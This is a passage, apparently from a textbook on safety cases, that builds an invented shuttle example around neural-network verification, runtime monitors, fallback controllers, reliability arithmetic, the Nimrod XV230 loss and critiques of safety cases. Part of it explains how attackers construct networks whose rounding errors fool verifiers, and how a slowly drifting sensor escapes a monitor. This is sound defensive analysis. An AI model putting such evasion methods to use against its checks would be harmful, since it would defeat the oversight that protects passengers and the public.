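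These numbers depend on assumptions about hardware. For the car, Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows it by a given amount at least 99% of the time, because separate tests could establish this. Their method adds up the possible failures of the parts, so the result for the whole car can't exceed 99%, however long the simulations run. Only brake tests could raise that limit. Even 99.81% is far below what the shuttle needs, so compositional verification on this scale supports only part of a safety case.

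### The program that runs the network

A verification tool usually analyses a network as a mathematical function, but the vehicle runs the network as a program on a particular chip. Computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In the usual double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1.

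Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, deliberately built networks that behave well in the form a verifier analyses but misbehave when the computer uses a certain precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested wrongly passed such networks.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a program that certifies that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer. The program had been formally verified and used exact arithmetic, but it issued false certificates for all three networks tested. For normally trained networks, the false certificates involved image changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice. But an attacker who controls the network can add huge constants that cancel in exact arithmetic and leave large rounding errors on a real computer.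 In the worst case, 7.9% of the certificates for ordinary test images were then false, while the network's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Developers who use a network from an outside supplier therefore have more reason to worry about rounding.

Murray's method adds a bound on the rounding error and rejects all the certificates that the attacks showed to be false. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, as an alternative. Engineers could also verify the network's program code directly, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the tools for this don't scale well to large networks.

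The shuttle's developer has an easier task because the steering network has only one input. If the camera software reports the offset in whole millimetres, there are 1,601 possible inputs from −0.8 m to 0.8 m. The developer can run them all on the shuttle's own computer and check that each command is within 0.2 m/s of −2 times the measurement. If the computer always gives the same output for the same input, this test will catch any rounding error that pushes a command outside that limit.

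### Failures at the edge of a proof

Other kinds of verified software have failed where they connect to unverified code. For their 2017 paper *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three systems that spread work over several computers, each with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and to stored files, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

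The study found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, so it isn't evidence against verifying them. It suggests that testing should focus on these boundaries. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that does this, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The shuttle has such a boundary between its camera software and its steering network. Suppose the camera team counts offsets to the left as positive and the steering team counts offsets to the right as positive. Both components can pass their own tests, but the assembled shuttle will steer away from the centre. Parking it 20 cm to the left of the centreline and reading the steering command would reveal the mistake in a minute. The team should repeat this check after every software update.

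### Monitors derived from the model

Someone may knock a camera a month after the system passes its tests, so a runtime monitor has to keep checking the assumptions. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex in 2014 to derive such monitors from a model that already has a safety proof. ModelPlex turns the model into a formula about two successive states and proves that, if the formula is true, the model allows the step between them. If every step so far has passed this check, the safety proof applies to what the system has done.

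The shuttle's monitor has only measured offsets to work with, so its formula has to allow for camera error. If the camera is never wrong by more than 10 cm, two successive measurements can differ from the model's prediction by 10 cm each, plus 2 cm for a push. The check is

|next measurement − present measurement − 0.1 × command| ≤ 0.22

If a knock suddenly shifts the measurements by 50 cm, they fail this check at once. But if the camera's mounting works loose and the error grows by 2 cm per step, no measurement differs from its prediction by more than 4 cm. After 2.5 seconds the error is 50 cm and the monitor has raised no alarm. A monitor that relies on a single sensor can't distinguish a slow drift in the sensor from real movement.

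The developer could add a sensor that fails for different reasons than the camera does. Suppose the university buries magnets along the centre of the lane, and a detector under the shuttle measures its offset from them to within 2 cm. The camera and detector readings should never differ by more than 12 cm, so the monitor raises an alarm if they do. If the detector is accurate and there is no alarm, the camera can't be wrong by more than 14 cm. The shuttle then stays within 34 cm of the centre, by the bound from the proof.

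Another kind of monitor checks whether conditions are suitable for the camera. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, designed one for a self-parking car. It estimates how reliable the car's object detector is from current readings of rain, fog, light and speed. It can give a warning before any error occurs, but it doesn't measure the detector's actual error.

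Engineers also have to check the limits such a monitor uses. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined theirs automatically from simulated runs. If their fog figures are visibility in metres, as in their table of conditions, one of the resulting rules accepts fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and rejects it when visibility is better, which seems backwards. A reviewer can catch such a mistake more easily in a written rule than in a neural network.

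### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a safe response. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture to provide one. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A simple verified controller stands by, and a switch gives it control before the machine reaches an unrecoverable state. The safety argument then depends mainly on the switch and the simple controller. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard first published for drones in 2017, describes such methods under the name run-time assurance.

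For the shuttle, the simple controller could steer by the magnets and brake to a stop. In this small example, the shuttle could just steer by the magnets all the time. Using both controllers is worthwhile when the complex one can do something the simple one can't, such as moving over early for a bicycle ahead.

The developer must prove that the switch happens early enough. Suppose the shuttle is 34 cm off centre when the camera's error jumps to 50 cm, and two more commands from the network reach the wheels before the fallback takes over. The offset is at most 41 cm after the first command and 47 cm after the second, so the shuttle is still in its safe region. A third command could take it to 52 cm. With an error of 1.14 m, a single command could take it to 54 cm. It would be safer to compare the two sensors before each command goes out and hold back the command if they disagree, but the check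 must fit into each cycle's tenth of a second.

The fallback must also be safe from wherever the shuttle is when it takes over. Locking the steering and braking sounds cautious, but at 2 m/s² the shuttle needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 18 km/h. In those 25 steps, pushes of 2 cm could move it 50 cm sideways, so this fallback would be safe only from the exact centre. If the fallback steers at −2 times the magnet reading instead, the bound on the next offset is

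0.8|*x*| + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.02

From 47 cm, this formula gives 40 cm after one step, and a shuttle that starts anywhere in the safe region stays there. But a nearly stationary shuttle can't move sideways as fast as the formula assumes, so the developer needs a separate model for the last few metres, with speed as a variable.

Lin and colleagues calculated a switching deadline of this kind for their rover, which navigates by camera in the dark. They assumed that its position error could grow by up to 10 cm for every second since it last used its headlights. Turning on the lights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, they worked out how long the rover could drive in the dark and still be safe once the lights came on. With this deadline, the rover avoided the collisions that had occurred without it and used its lights only when necessary.

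A verified switch can still receive bad information. Vin and colleagues proved that a filter in their car always brakes when the measured distance to the vehicle ahead is too short. If the car measures 30 m when the real distance is 10 m, the filter does not brake, even though the proof is correct. The shuttle's monitor depends on its magnet detector in the same way, so the developer must also test the detector against the surveying instrument.

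The shuttle also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the network regained control as soon as the two sensors agreed, the shuttle might still be at an offset of 45 cm, but the proof of the 34 cm limit covers only a shuttle that starts within 34 cm. The network should therefore regain control only after the shuttle is back within that distance and a technician has inspected the camera.

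## Placing the proof in the safety case

Claim 1 of the shuttle's argument, that injuries from leaving the lane stay within their share of the limit, previously had no support. The developer now has a proof about the steering policy, recordings of the real shuttle, and a monitor that compares the camera with magnets in the road. The argument has to connect all of these to injuries, because the proof's conclusion is only about an offset in an equation.

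### The lane-departure branch

The outline below shows the branch, again with invented figures. Each bottom-level claim comes with its evidence and one defeater.

- Claim 1: injuries from leaving the lane stay within 10% of the limit for passengers, 25% for pedestrians and 20% for cyclists.
  - Claim 1.1 (region): while the shuttle's offset is at most 0.5 m, no part of the shuttle is outside the lane.
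    - Evidence: a survey of the lane edges, the shuttle's width with its mirrors folded, and recordings of its heading.
    - Defeater: a contractor may repaint the edge line closer to the centre.
  - Claim 1.2 (rate): the shuttle leaves this region at most once in 100,000 operating hours.
    - Claim 1.2.1 (proof): in the model, a shuttle that starts inside the region stays there while the assumptions hold.
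      - Evidence: the derivation, which a second engineer has checked.
      - Defeater: the real shuttle may pull out of its parking bay 60 cm off centre.
    - Claim 1.2.2 (model): apart from a small push, the shuttle moves as the equation predicts.
      - Evidence: recorded laps with a surveying instrument on board.
      - Defeater: nobody recorded a lap with every seat occupied.
    - Claim 1.2.3 (tool): the network's command really does stay within 0.2 m/s of −2 times the measured offset.
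      - Evidence: two verification tools from different developers agree.
      - Defeater: both tools may read the network through the same faulty file converter.
    - Claim 1.2.4 (code): the shuttle's computer gives the same commands as the verified network.
      - Evidence: a test of all 1,601 possible inputs.
      - Defeater: the test ran on a workshop computer with a different chip.
    - Claim 1.2.5 (breaches): the assumptions about camera error, pushes and timing fail at most once in 10,000 hours.
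      - Evidence: 30,000 hours of driving without a breach.
      - Defeater: the hours may include too few winter afternoons.
    - Claim 1.2.6 (response): after at least 95% of breaches, the monitor reacts in time and the fallback stops the shuttle inside the region.
      - Evidence: 60 deliberate breaches on a closed track.
      - Defeater: all 60 may have been sudden faults, whereas a loose camera drifts slowly.
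  - Claim 1.3 (harm): at most one departure in 80 seriously injures a passenger, one in 32 a pedestrian and one in 40 a cyclist.
    - Evidence: counts of people beside the lane, and crash records at similar speeds.
    - Defeater: the counts may come from the summer holidays, when the footway is quiet.

The developer must answer each defeater before anyone should accept the branch. To answer the one about the parking bay, the developer could keep the network switched off until the magnet detector shows an offset below 40 cm.

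Some of the support can come from other companies. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, points out that a well-supported claim about a subsystem can serve as evidence in the case for the whole system. If the camera's supplier has a safety case supporting a limit on the camera's measurement error, the shuttle's developer can cite that limit, provided the supplier's case covers low sun on a wet road.

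### From broken assumptions to a departure rate

If claims 1.2.1 to 1.2.4 are true, the shuttle can leave its region only after an assumption has failed. It stays inside even then if the monitor and fallback do their job. So

departures per hour ≤ breaches per hour × fraction of breaches with a failed response

The developer can measure the two factors on the right separately. The shuttles drive 30,000 hours without a breach, so by the rule of three the 95% upper limit on the breach rate is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000 hours. Engineers then break the assumptions on purpose 60 times, for example by twisting the camera or delaying its data. The shuttle copes every time, so the upper limit on the fraction of failed responses is 3/60, or 5%. Multiplying the limits gives

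1/10,000 × 1/20 = 5/1,000,000

That is five departures in a million hours, half the permitted ten. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that either is too low is at most 10%. The developer can therefore have at least 90% confidence in the result.

To establish the permitted rate with the same 90% confidence by driving alone, the shuttles would need to drive for about 230,000 hours without a departure. That would take ten shuttles eleven and a half years, compared with 18 months for the 30,000 hours. Establishing a rate of five in a million by driving alone would take about 460,000 hours.

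Either one breach in the 30,000 hours or one failed response in the 60 trials would raise the limit on departures to about eight in a million, which is still acceptable. Both together would raise it to about 12 in a million, which is too high.

The calculation depends on a complete list of assumptions. Suppose the steering computer overheats and freezes on average once every 50,000 hours, and neither the list nor the trials include this fault. If the shuttle leaves its region each time, the fault alone causes 20 departures in a million hours, twice the permitted rate. There is a 55% chance that the fault wouldn't occur in 30,000 hours.

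The deliberate breaches must also resemble real ones. If one real breach in five is a slow drift that the monitor always misses, at least 20% of responses will fail, however well the shuttle handles 60 sudden faults. The rate could then be as high as 20 in a million. A colleague who didn't design the monitor should list every way each assumption could fail, and the engineers should choose the trials from that list, with more trials for the likelier failures.

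A trial should count as a success only if the shuttle stops inside its region. If the engineers ended each trial when the alarm sounded, they would not test the fallback. A fallback that failed after one alarm in 20 could cause another five departures per million hours and use up the whole allowance.

The developer also needs an independent way to detect breaches during the 30,000 hours. The monitor's log isn't enough, because it doesn't record the breaches the monitor missed. For the camera, the developer can use the surveying instrument as the comparison.

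Unlike an ordinary driving record, these hours largely remain valid if the developer retrains the steering network and verifies it again, because they measure the camera, the road and the computer's timing. This holds only if the new network doesn't drive the shuttle in a way that changes what the camera sees, such as much closer to the kerb.

### What a little doubt does to a small number

All of this assumes that claims 1.2.1 to 1.2.4 are true. Suppose the developer is 99% sure of them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study what an expert may claim about a probability of failure despite some doubt about that claim. They start from the view that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability.

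Let *y* be the claimed limit on the chance of failure, and *x* the doubt that the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance of failure is at most *y*. If it is false, the worst possibility is that the system always fails. The overall chance of failure is then at most

*x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × *y* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For the shuttle's next hour, *y* is five in a million and *x* is 1%, so the result is slightly more than one in 100. The doubt contributes about 2,000 times as much as the claimed limit, so improving the camera or the monitor would hardly change the total. To get down to ten in a million by this formula, the developer would have to reduce the doubt to five in a million, and nobody can be that sure of a verification tool.

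The developer usually knows something about how a shuttle with a faulty proof would behave, which this worst case ignores. For instance, suppose a bug makes the tool understate how far the network's command can stray from −2 times the measurement. With a camera accurate to 10 cm, the shuttle would still stay in its region if the command strayed by up to 0.6 m/s, three times the reported limit. The claim about the tool could therefore be false without the shuttle being dangerous.

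A driving record helps even more. Suppose the shuttles drive another 10,000 hours, separate from the 30,000, and never leave the region. A shuttle that left it every hour would have done so on the first day. The departure rate that now matters most is about one in 10,000 hours. A shuttle with a higher rate would probably have been caught, and one with a lower rate does less harm. A shuttle that leaves its region once in 10,000 hours has a 37% chance of getting through the trial, so the 1% doubt now contributes about

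0.01 × 0.37 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.4/1,000,000

The total is about 5.4 in a million instead of one in 100.

The joint confidence of 90% also leaves 10% doubt. A confidence level isn't strictly the probability that a claim is true, but treating it as one gives a rough check. With 11% doubt in all, the same calculation gives a little over nine in a million, which keeps the branch just within the permitted rate. With 20% doubt, it would give about 12 in a million. Because the margin is small, a reviewer has good reason to ask how the developer arrived at 1%.

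### A simple second channel

Doubt weakens a safety case less when it concerns a backup. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is complicated and presumably contains faults, so its developer can claim only that it seldom fails. Channel B, which they call "possibly perfect", is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults.

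It would be wrong to multiply the two channels' failure rates, because the same heavy rain could defeat both. Perfection, by contrast, doesn't vary with the weather. Channel B either contains a fault or it doesn't. If it is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. So, with *p* for the chance that A fails when needed and *q* for the chance that B is imperfect,

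chance that the system fails ≤ *p* × *q*

On the shuttle, the network steering by camera is channel A, and the magnet monitor with its fallback is channel B. Breaches occur at most once in 10,000 hours. If the developer is 99% sure that the monitor and fallback are perfect, the limit on departures is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

In the single-channel calculation, a 1% doubt added one in 100 to the chance of failure, whereas here the same doubt cuts the rate to a hundredth. This is a good reason to verify a simple backup before attempting to verify a complicated network.

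The bound requires a second channel that could plausibly be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* as never failing in a specific operating environment, and add that nobody can be certain of it. A rule that compares two sensor readings and steers towards the magnets could meet that definition, but another neural network probably could not. Even the simple rule would not be perfect if the environment included roadworks where workers had removed the magnets.

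The 99% is a judgement, not a result of the formula, though a proof can be a strong reason for it. Zhao and colleagues use a Bayesian calculation to show how that judgement should change as the software runs without failing. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means failing so rarely that the failures make no practical difference. An engineer may find this easier to believe than perfection of a real device with wires and magnets.

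A harder problem is that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels may be linked. If one team built both channels from the same wrong map of the lane, discovering the error would lower confidence in both. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can still get a cautious bound from three estimates. One way to do this is to add an estimate *c* of the chance that a shared mistake defeats both channels, which gives

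*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p* × *q*

If *c* is only 10 in a million for the next hour, the shuttle's limit rises from one in a million to 11 in a million, which is above the permitted rate. The developer should therefore look hardest for mistakes that both channels could share, such as an error in the lane survey.

Littlewood and Rushby also extend the analysis to backups that act when they aren't needed, and to aircraft designs in which a simple monitor checks a complex system. The shuttle's monitor can raise false alarms too, so Claim 6, on rear collisions, has to allow for the stops they cause.

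### Software that links proofs to arguments

Engineers have usually included a proof in a safety case by citing it at the bottom of the argument. The reader has to trust that the proof supports the argument, and the citation can go out of date when the system changes. Several research groups have built software that shows how the proof supports the argument or updates the link between them automatically.

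Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, describe AdvoCATE, a NASA program that turns the steps of a proof into part of the argument. They applied it to the autopilot of the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. The plain-language claim is that the software correctly calculates the command for the aileron, the flap that rolls the aircraft. An engineer translates this claim into a formal statement about a variable in the source code. The tool AutoCert breaks the statement into logical conditions, which an automatic theorem prover proves.

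AdvoCATE also adds claims to the argument that the variable stands for the aileron command and that the formal statement means the same as the original requirement. Each needs its own support, because the theorem prover can't check either. The argument also records an assumption that another variable holds the aircraft's actual altitude, and the proof would still succeed if the altimeter were wrong.

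One slice of the Swift's safety case, from a hazard down to the software proofs, has more than 500 elements. AdvoCATE lets a reader fold parts of the argument into a single box. Denney and Pai expect such automation to save effort and prevent badly formed arguments.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues consider an imagined robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. A small supervising program slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. Using a model checker, a tool that explores every state a model can reach, they showed that the program never gets stuck and always responds to the same inputs in the same way. They also specified further properties to check, such as that the program ignores the operator's commands once it has slowed or stopped the robot.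 They use a second model, which includes chance events, to calculate figures such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

The software rebuilds part of the argument whenever an engineer saves a new version of the probabilistic properties. An engineer still has to link the results from the first model by hand, and checking assumptions during operation remains future work. The generated argument lists each property and its result, but someone would have to add the claim that the model's probabilities match a real robot in a real store.

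A generated argument can also hide an error in translating a property into a formula. Abeywickrama and colleagues say one property guarantees that warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to its cautious mode. The printed formula requires only that, at some point, the radiation is at warning level and the robot is in that mode. A robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second would satisfy it. A reviewer could catch this kind of error by checking AdvoCATE's claim about what a formal statement means.

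Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, try to prevent such errors with templates. An engineer fills in a sentence such as "When this event occurs, that event shall also be seen", and their software turns it into a formal statement, has a suitable tool check it, and puts the result into the safety case. If the check fails, the case records the failure. They tried this on models of four robots written in RoboChart, a language for describing robot software:

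| Robot | One of the properties checked | States in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mail robot | The chance of running out of power at each office is below 50% | 8 |
| Painting robot | The high-voltage setting goes to zero when the power supply is off | 7 |
| Underwater vehicle | The safety program never gets stuck | 5 |
| Maintenance robot | The memory module answers every request for an image | 25 |

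The generated formal statements led to the same verdicts as the handwritten ones from earlier research, where those existed. Verifying the underwater vehicle required a theorem prover because its model contains real numbers, which the model checker couldn't handle.

Excluding verification, the automatic steps took less than a second for each robot, but an engineer needed 5 to 10 minutes to fill in each template. Yan and colleagues estimate that this saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing a formal statement and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the case, so an expert may save no time the first time. The benefit comes when the software changes, because the tools can then repeat every check automatically.

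A requirement can be inadequate even when the safety case traces it all the way to a result. For example, the mail robot's eight offices could each have a one in eight chance of being the place where it runs out of power. The check for each office would pass, although the robot would be certain to run out at one of them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on valid requirements and models, and that their examples are smaller than industrial systems.

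In *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*, Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019) present a pattern whose top claim is that the robot is safe relative to a named model. The assumptions about the robot's surroundings appear beside that claim. To show that something is always true, they look for an invariant, as the shuttle's developer did. They also give conditions under which an engineer can replace a simple model with a more detailed one and keep the earlier guarantees. Their example is a ground robot, which they model very abstractly at first and later with path planning and emergency braking.

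The shuttle's developer could use the same approach to add speed to the model, because the proof must include speed to cover the last few metres of a stop. The phrase "in the model" in claim 1.2.1 follows Gleirscher and colleagues' example.

### How much the proof should carry

Denney and Pai treat proof as one kind of evidence among several. They think it suits a claim that software computes the right result, whereas a claim about reliability may need tests or realistic simulation. Likewise, in the shuttle's branch, the proof shows that the shuttle stays in its region while the assumptions hold, and driving and trials show how often those assumptions fail.

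Other researchers want a proof at the centre. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of AI systems for critical uses provide a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. On the shuttle, these correspond to the equation for the offset, the safe region and the verification tool.

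The argument for this approach is strongest where a failure would do too much harm for people to learn by trial and error. Tests cover only the situations somebody tried, and a capable system may meet new ones or behave differently in them. A certificate also reduces the need to trust the developer, since a regulator can check it with separate software.

Critics can object that nobody has a reliable world model for most of what matters. The shuttle's position in its lane is a single number, but no equation describes what a group of students will do when a lecture ends. Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, just as the shuttle's model allows any push up to 2 cm. That works well for pushes, but a shuttle that allowed for everything a pedestrian might do could hardly move. Narrowing the range makes the proof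 useful again, but somebody then has to show from observations how often people behave in ways that fall outside it.

The specification poses a similar problem, because a requirement like "don't seriously injure anyone" is hard to write as a formula. Developers can instead prove a narrower property that is easy to formalise, such as "stay within 0.5 m of the centre", but they then need an ordinary argument, with evidence about real injuries, to connect that property to the harm. Claims 1.1 and 1.3 make this argument for the shuttle.

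Every number in the branch came from driving or trials, but the developer can multiply them only because of the proof. Without it, the shuttle might leave its region when nothing was wrong with the camera, the road or the computer, because the network steered badly at some offset nobody had tried. Counting breaches would not account for such departures, and the developer would again need 230,000 hours of driving.

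How much weight a proof should have therefore depends on how much of the main claim its model can express. For a robot arm in a locked cage, whose main danger is hitting the cage wall, a proof about its reach could support most of the safety case. The shuttle's proof supports much less. Even if the shuttle never left its lane, the other hazards could still use up 75% of the limit on pedestrian injuries. Failing to stop for someone ahead has the largest share, 50% of the limit, and the lane-keeping model includes neither pedestrians nor brakes. A developer with one more month would probably prevent more injuries by testing the brakes and pedestrian detection than by tightening the bound on the steering network.

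## Reviewing the case and keeping it valid in service

The shuttle's developer wrote the safety case and wants the shuttle to run, so someone else has to look for flaws in the argument before anyone relies on it. A reviewer with two weeks can't check hundreds of claims and has to choose which ones to examine.

### A review in five steps

The reviewer starts by comparing the main claim with what the operator will actually do. The shuttle's claim covers daylight only. If the last departure is at 17:30, the case doesn't cover the evening runs in December, when it is dark well before then. The reviewer can find this gap from the timetable, without any mathematics. The reviewer also checks the claim against the route map and the software version installed at the depot.

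The reviewer next checks the side-claims, especially the one that the hazard list is complete. The reviewer should write a separate list before opening the developer's, because it is hard to think of new hazards after reading someone else's list. Talking to people who use the stops also helps. A wheelchair user might point out that a pedestrian could trip over the boarding ramp where it sticks out across the footway, which none of the shuttle's six hazard claims covers.

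The third step is to trace two or three branches down to the raw evidence. One should cover the greatest risk, which for the shuttle is failing to stop for someone ahead, and another should be the branch that looks weakest. A third should be picked at random so that the developer can't predict where the reviewer will look.

Raw evidence means the log files that the case summarizes. The lane-departure branch relies on 60 deliberate breaches, and the shuttle stopped within its region in all of them. Suppose the track's log shows 63 breaches, including three in which the shuttle stopped outside its region, and the engineers discarded those three as operator error. Counting them as failures raises the upper limit on failed responses from 5% to about 12%. The upper limit on departures then rises from five to about 12 in a million hours, above the permitted ten. The engineers may have had good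 reason to discard the three trials, but the reviewer should ask whether they would have discarded a success on the same grounds.

Fourth, the reviewer lists every assumption behind the proof and asks who checks that each one still holds. A useful answer gives the instrument, the limit, the person who receives the alarm and what that person does, including at weekends. For example, the shuttle's monitor depends on magnets in the road, which a contractor could dig out when resurfacing part of the loop. If nobody is responsible for telling the operator before the next departure, the reviewer has found a defeater.

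The last step is to look for evidence the developer left out. The reviewer can compare the tests the developer planned with the tests the case reports, then ask for repair records, passenger complaints and earlier drafts. The reviewer should also ask each engineer separately what worries them most, and count the unresolved entries in the hazard log, since many of them can go unnoticed in a long document.

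### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

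*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". An extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* concludes that proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Bruxelles2 (2009) reports that the inquiry held about ten people responsible, half from the ministry and half from the two companies.

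Haddon-Cave saw the root problem as a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as a document to complete rather than as a search for hazards. According to the inquiry, BAE Systems handed over its work with 40% of the hazards still open and 30% unclassified. A reviewer who counted the unresolved entries would have seen that the analysis was unfinished.

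The Nimrod's 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Three design flaws contributed to the fire, and the last dated from 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had flown with all three for only about 12 years, and those years had included incidents that should have served as warnings. The people who relied on the full record were therefore partly counting hours flown with a different design, as a robotaxi company does when it pools the records of all its software versions.

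### Fallacies in published arguments

Unlike the people behind the Nimrod case, many writers make honest attempts at an argument and still reason badly. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined published safety arguments and combined the faults they found with a survey of fallacies in general. They wanted to help engineers with no training in logic. Here are six of their fallacies, with invented examples from the shuttle:

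| Fallacy | Example | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing from ignorance | No passenger has reported poor steering, so the steering is good | Would a passenger notice an offset of 45 cm? |
| Ambiguity | "Departure" means leaving the safe region in one branch and leaving a stop in another | Does each term keep one meaning throughout? |
| Fallacious composition | The camera and the network each passed, so together they steer safely | Who tested them together? |
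| Ignoring counter-evidence | The case reports 60 successful trials and leaves out three failures | How many trials did the track log record? |
| Pseudo-precision | The shuttle handles 99.37% of situations | Who wrote the list of situations? |
| Appeal to common practice | Other operators use the same camera | Do their routes have low sun on wet roads? |

A reviewer can use such a table as a checklist, but finding a fallacy doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The shuttle may steer well even if its developer's only evidence is that no passengers have complained. The reviewer should ask for better evidence rather than treat the fallacy as a danger.

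### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, doubts that better reasoning is enough, because the goal of a safety case invites confirmation bias, the habit of noticing and accepting whatever supports an existing belief. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, so Leveson would ask the engineer to show how it could be unsafe, as hazard analysis does. Leveson also objects that the evidence for safety cases consists mostly of anecdotes and opinions.

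The Nimrod is a strong example of the first objection, but Haddon-Cave, who knew that case better than most, didn't recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", make them shorter and easier to understand, and have the operator's own staff write them. The new name would at least direct writers towards what could go wrong.

Defenders can add that bias affects every method. An inspector with a checklist can also tick a box because the aircraft has flown for 30 years. Recording defeaters, or having a separate team write a countercase, builds Leveson's advice into the safety case. And after a hazard analysis has listed the dangers, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explain why, which is effectively a safety case. The bias objection therefore seems decisive against cases that only their supporters read, but much weaker when a determined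 critic reviews them.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer. The fall in British offshore accidents had other possible causes, and HSE's interviews recorded only what managers thought. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It sorts the claimed benefits into seven kinds and sets out the evidence for and against each. Such a survey can show why people expect safety cases to help, but not how many accidents they prevent.

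Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose an industry averages two disasters per decade, and safety cases would halve that rate if they worked. If they did nothing, there would still be a 41% chance of one disaster or none in the next decade. A regulator who introduced safety cases and then saw one disaster would have learned very little about whether they worked.

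Leveson's preferred alternatives face the same problem. The U.S. Navy started its SUBSAFE programme after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. The programme certifies submarines against fixed requirements, with strict rules about evidence, and the Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. The record is impressive, but it comes from one disciplined organisation with a narrow range of machines, and nobody knows how those submarines would have fared under a different safety programme. Until better studies exist, a regulator has no good reason to inspect a system less closely just because it has an accepted safety case.

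### What an independent audit covers

The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so having an outsider isn't enough. It also matters what the outsider examines. In 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read the company's policies on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the process, and interviewed employees to check that staff follow those policies. They compared the programme with a guide to safety case assessment from AVSC, an industry consortium, and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and found that it met both.

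That audit covered how Waymo writes and assesses its safety cases. The company's account doesn't mention the auditors rerunning tests, recalculating the predicted collision risk or judging whether the release thresholds are strict enough. Auditors reviewing the shuttle developer's process could likewise confirm that a second engineer checks every derivation and still not notice that the 17:30 departure runs in the dark.

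Process audits are useful because a sound process carries over from one release to the next, whereas a company that updates its software every few weeks would need a new product review each time. Such an audit shows the public that the company has a method and follows it. Someone outside the company still has to read the case and trace its evidence to learn whether the method produced a true conclusion.

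TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, in which a vehicle that is unsure of its surroundings asks a person for information. The auditors looked at training and spent several days watching the operation. Waymo says its vehicles don't rely solely on these answers. An incident in January 2026 tested that claim.

### Indicators tied to claims

After the shuttle enters service, its operator needs to know whether the claims are still true. The safety case standard UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, each of which measures something relevant to a particular claim and has a threshold. A measurement beyond the threshold means that the claim is false or at least in doubt. A count of kilometres driven isn't such an indicator, because no value of it would contradict a claim.

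The operator of ten shuttles might choose these indicators, again with invented figures:

| Claim in the case | What the operator measures | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
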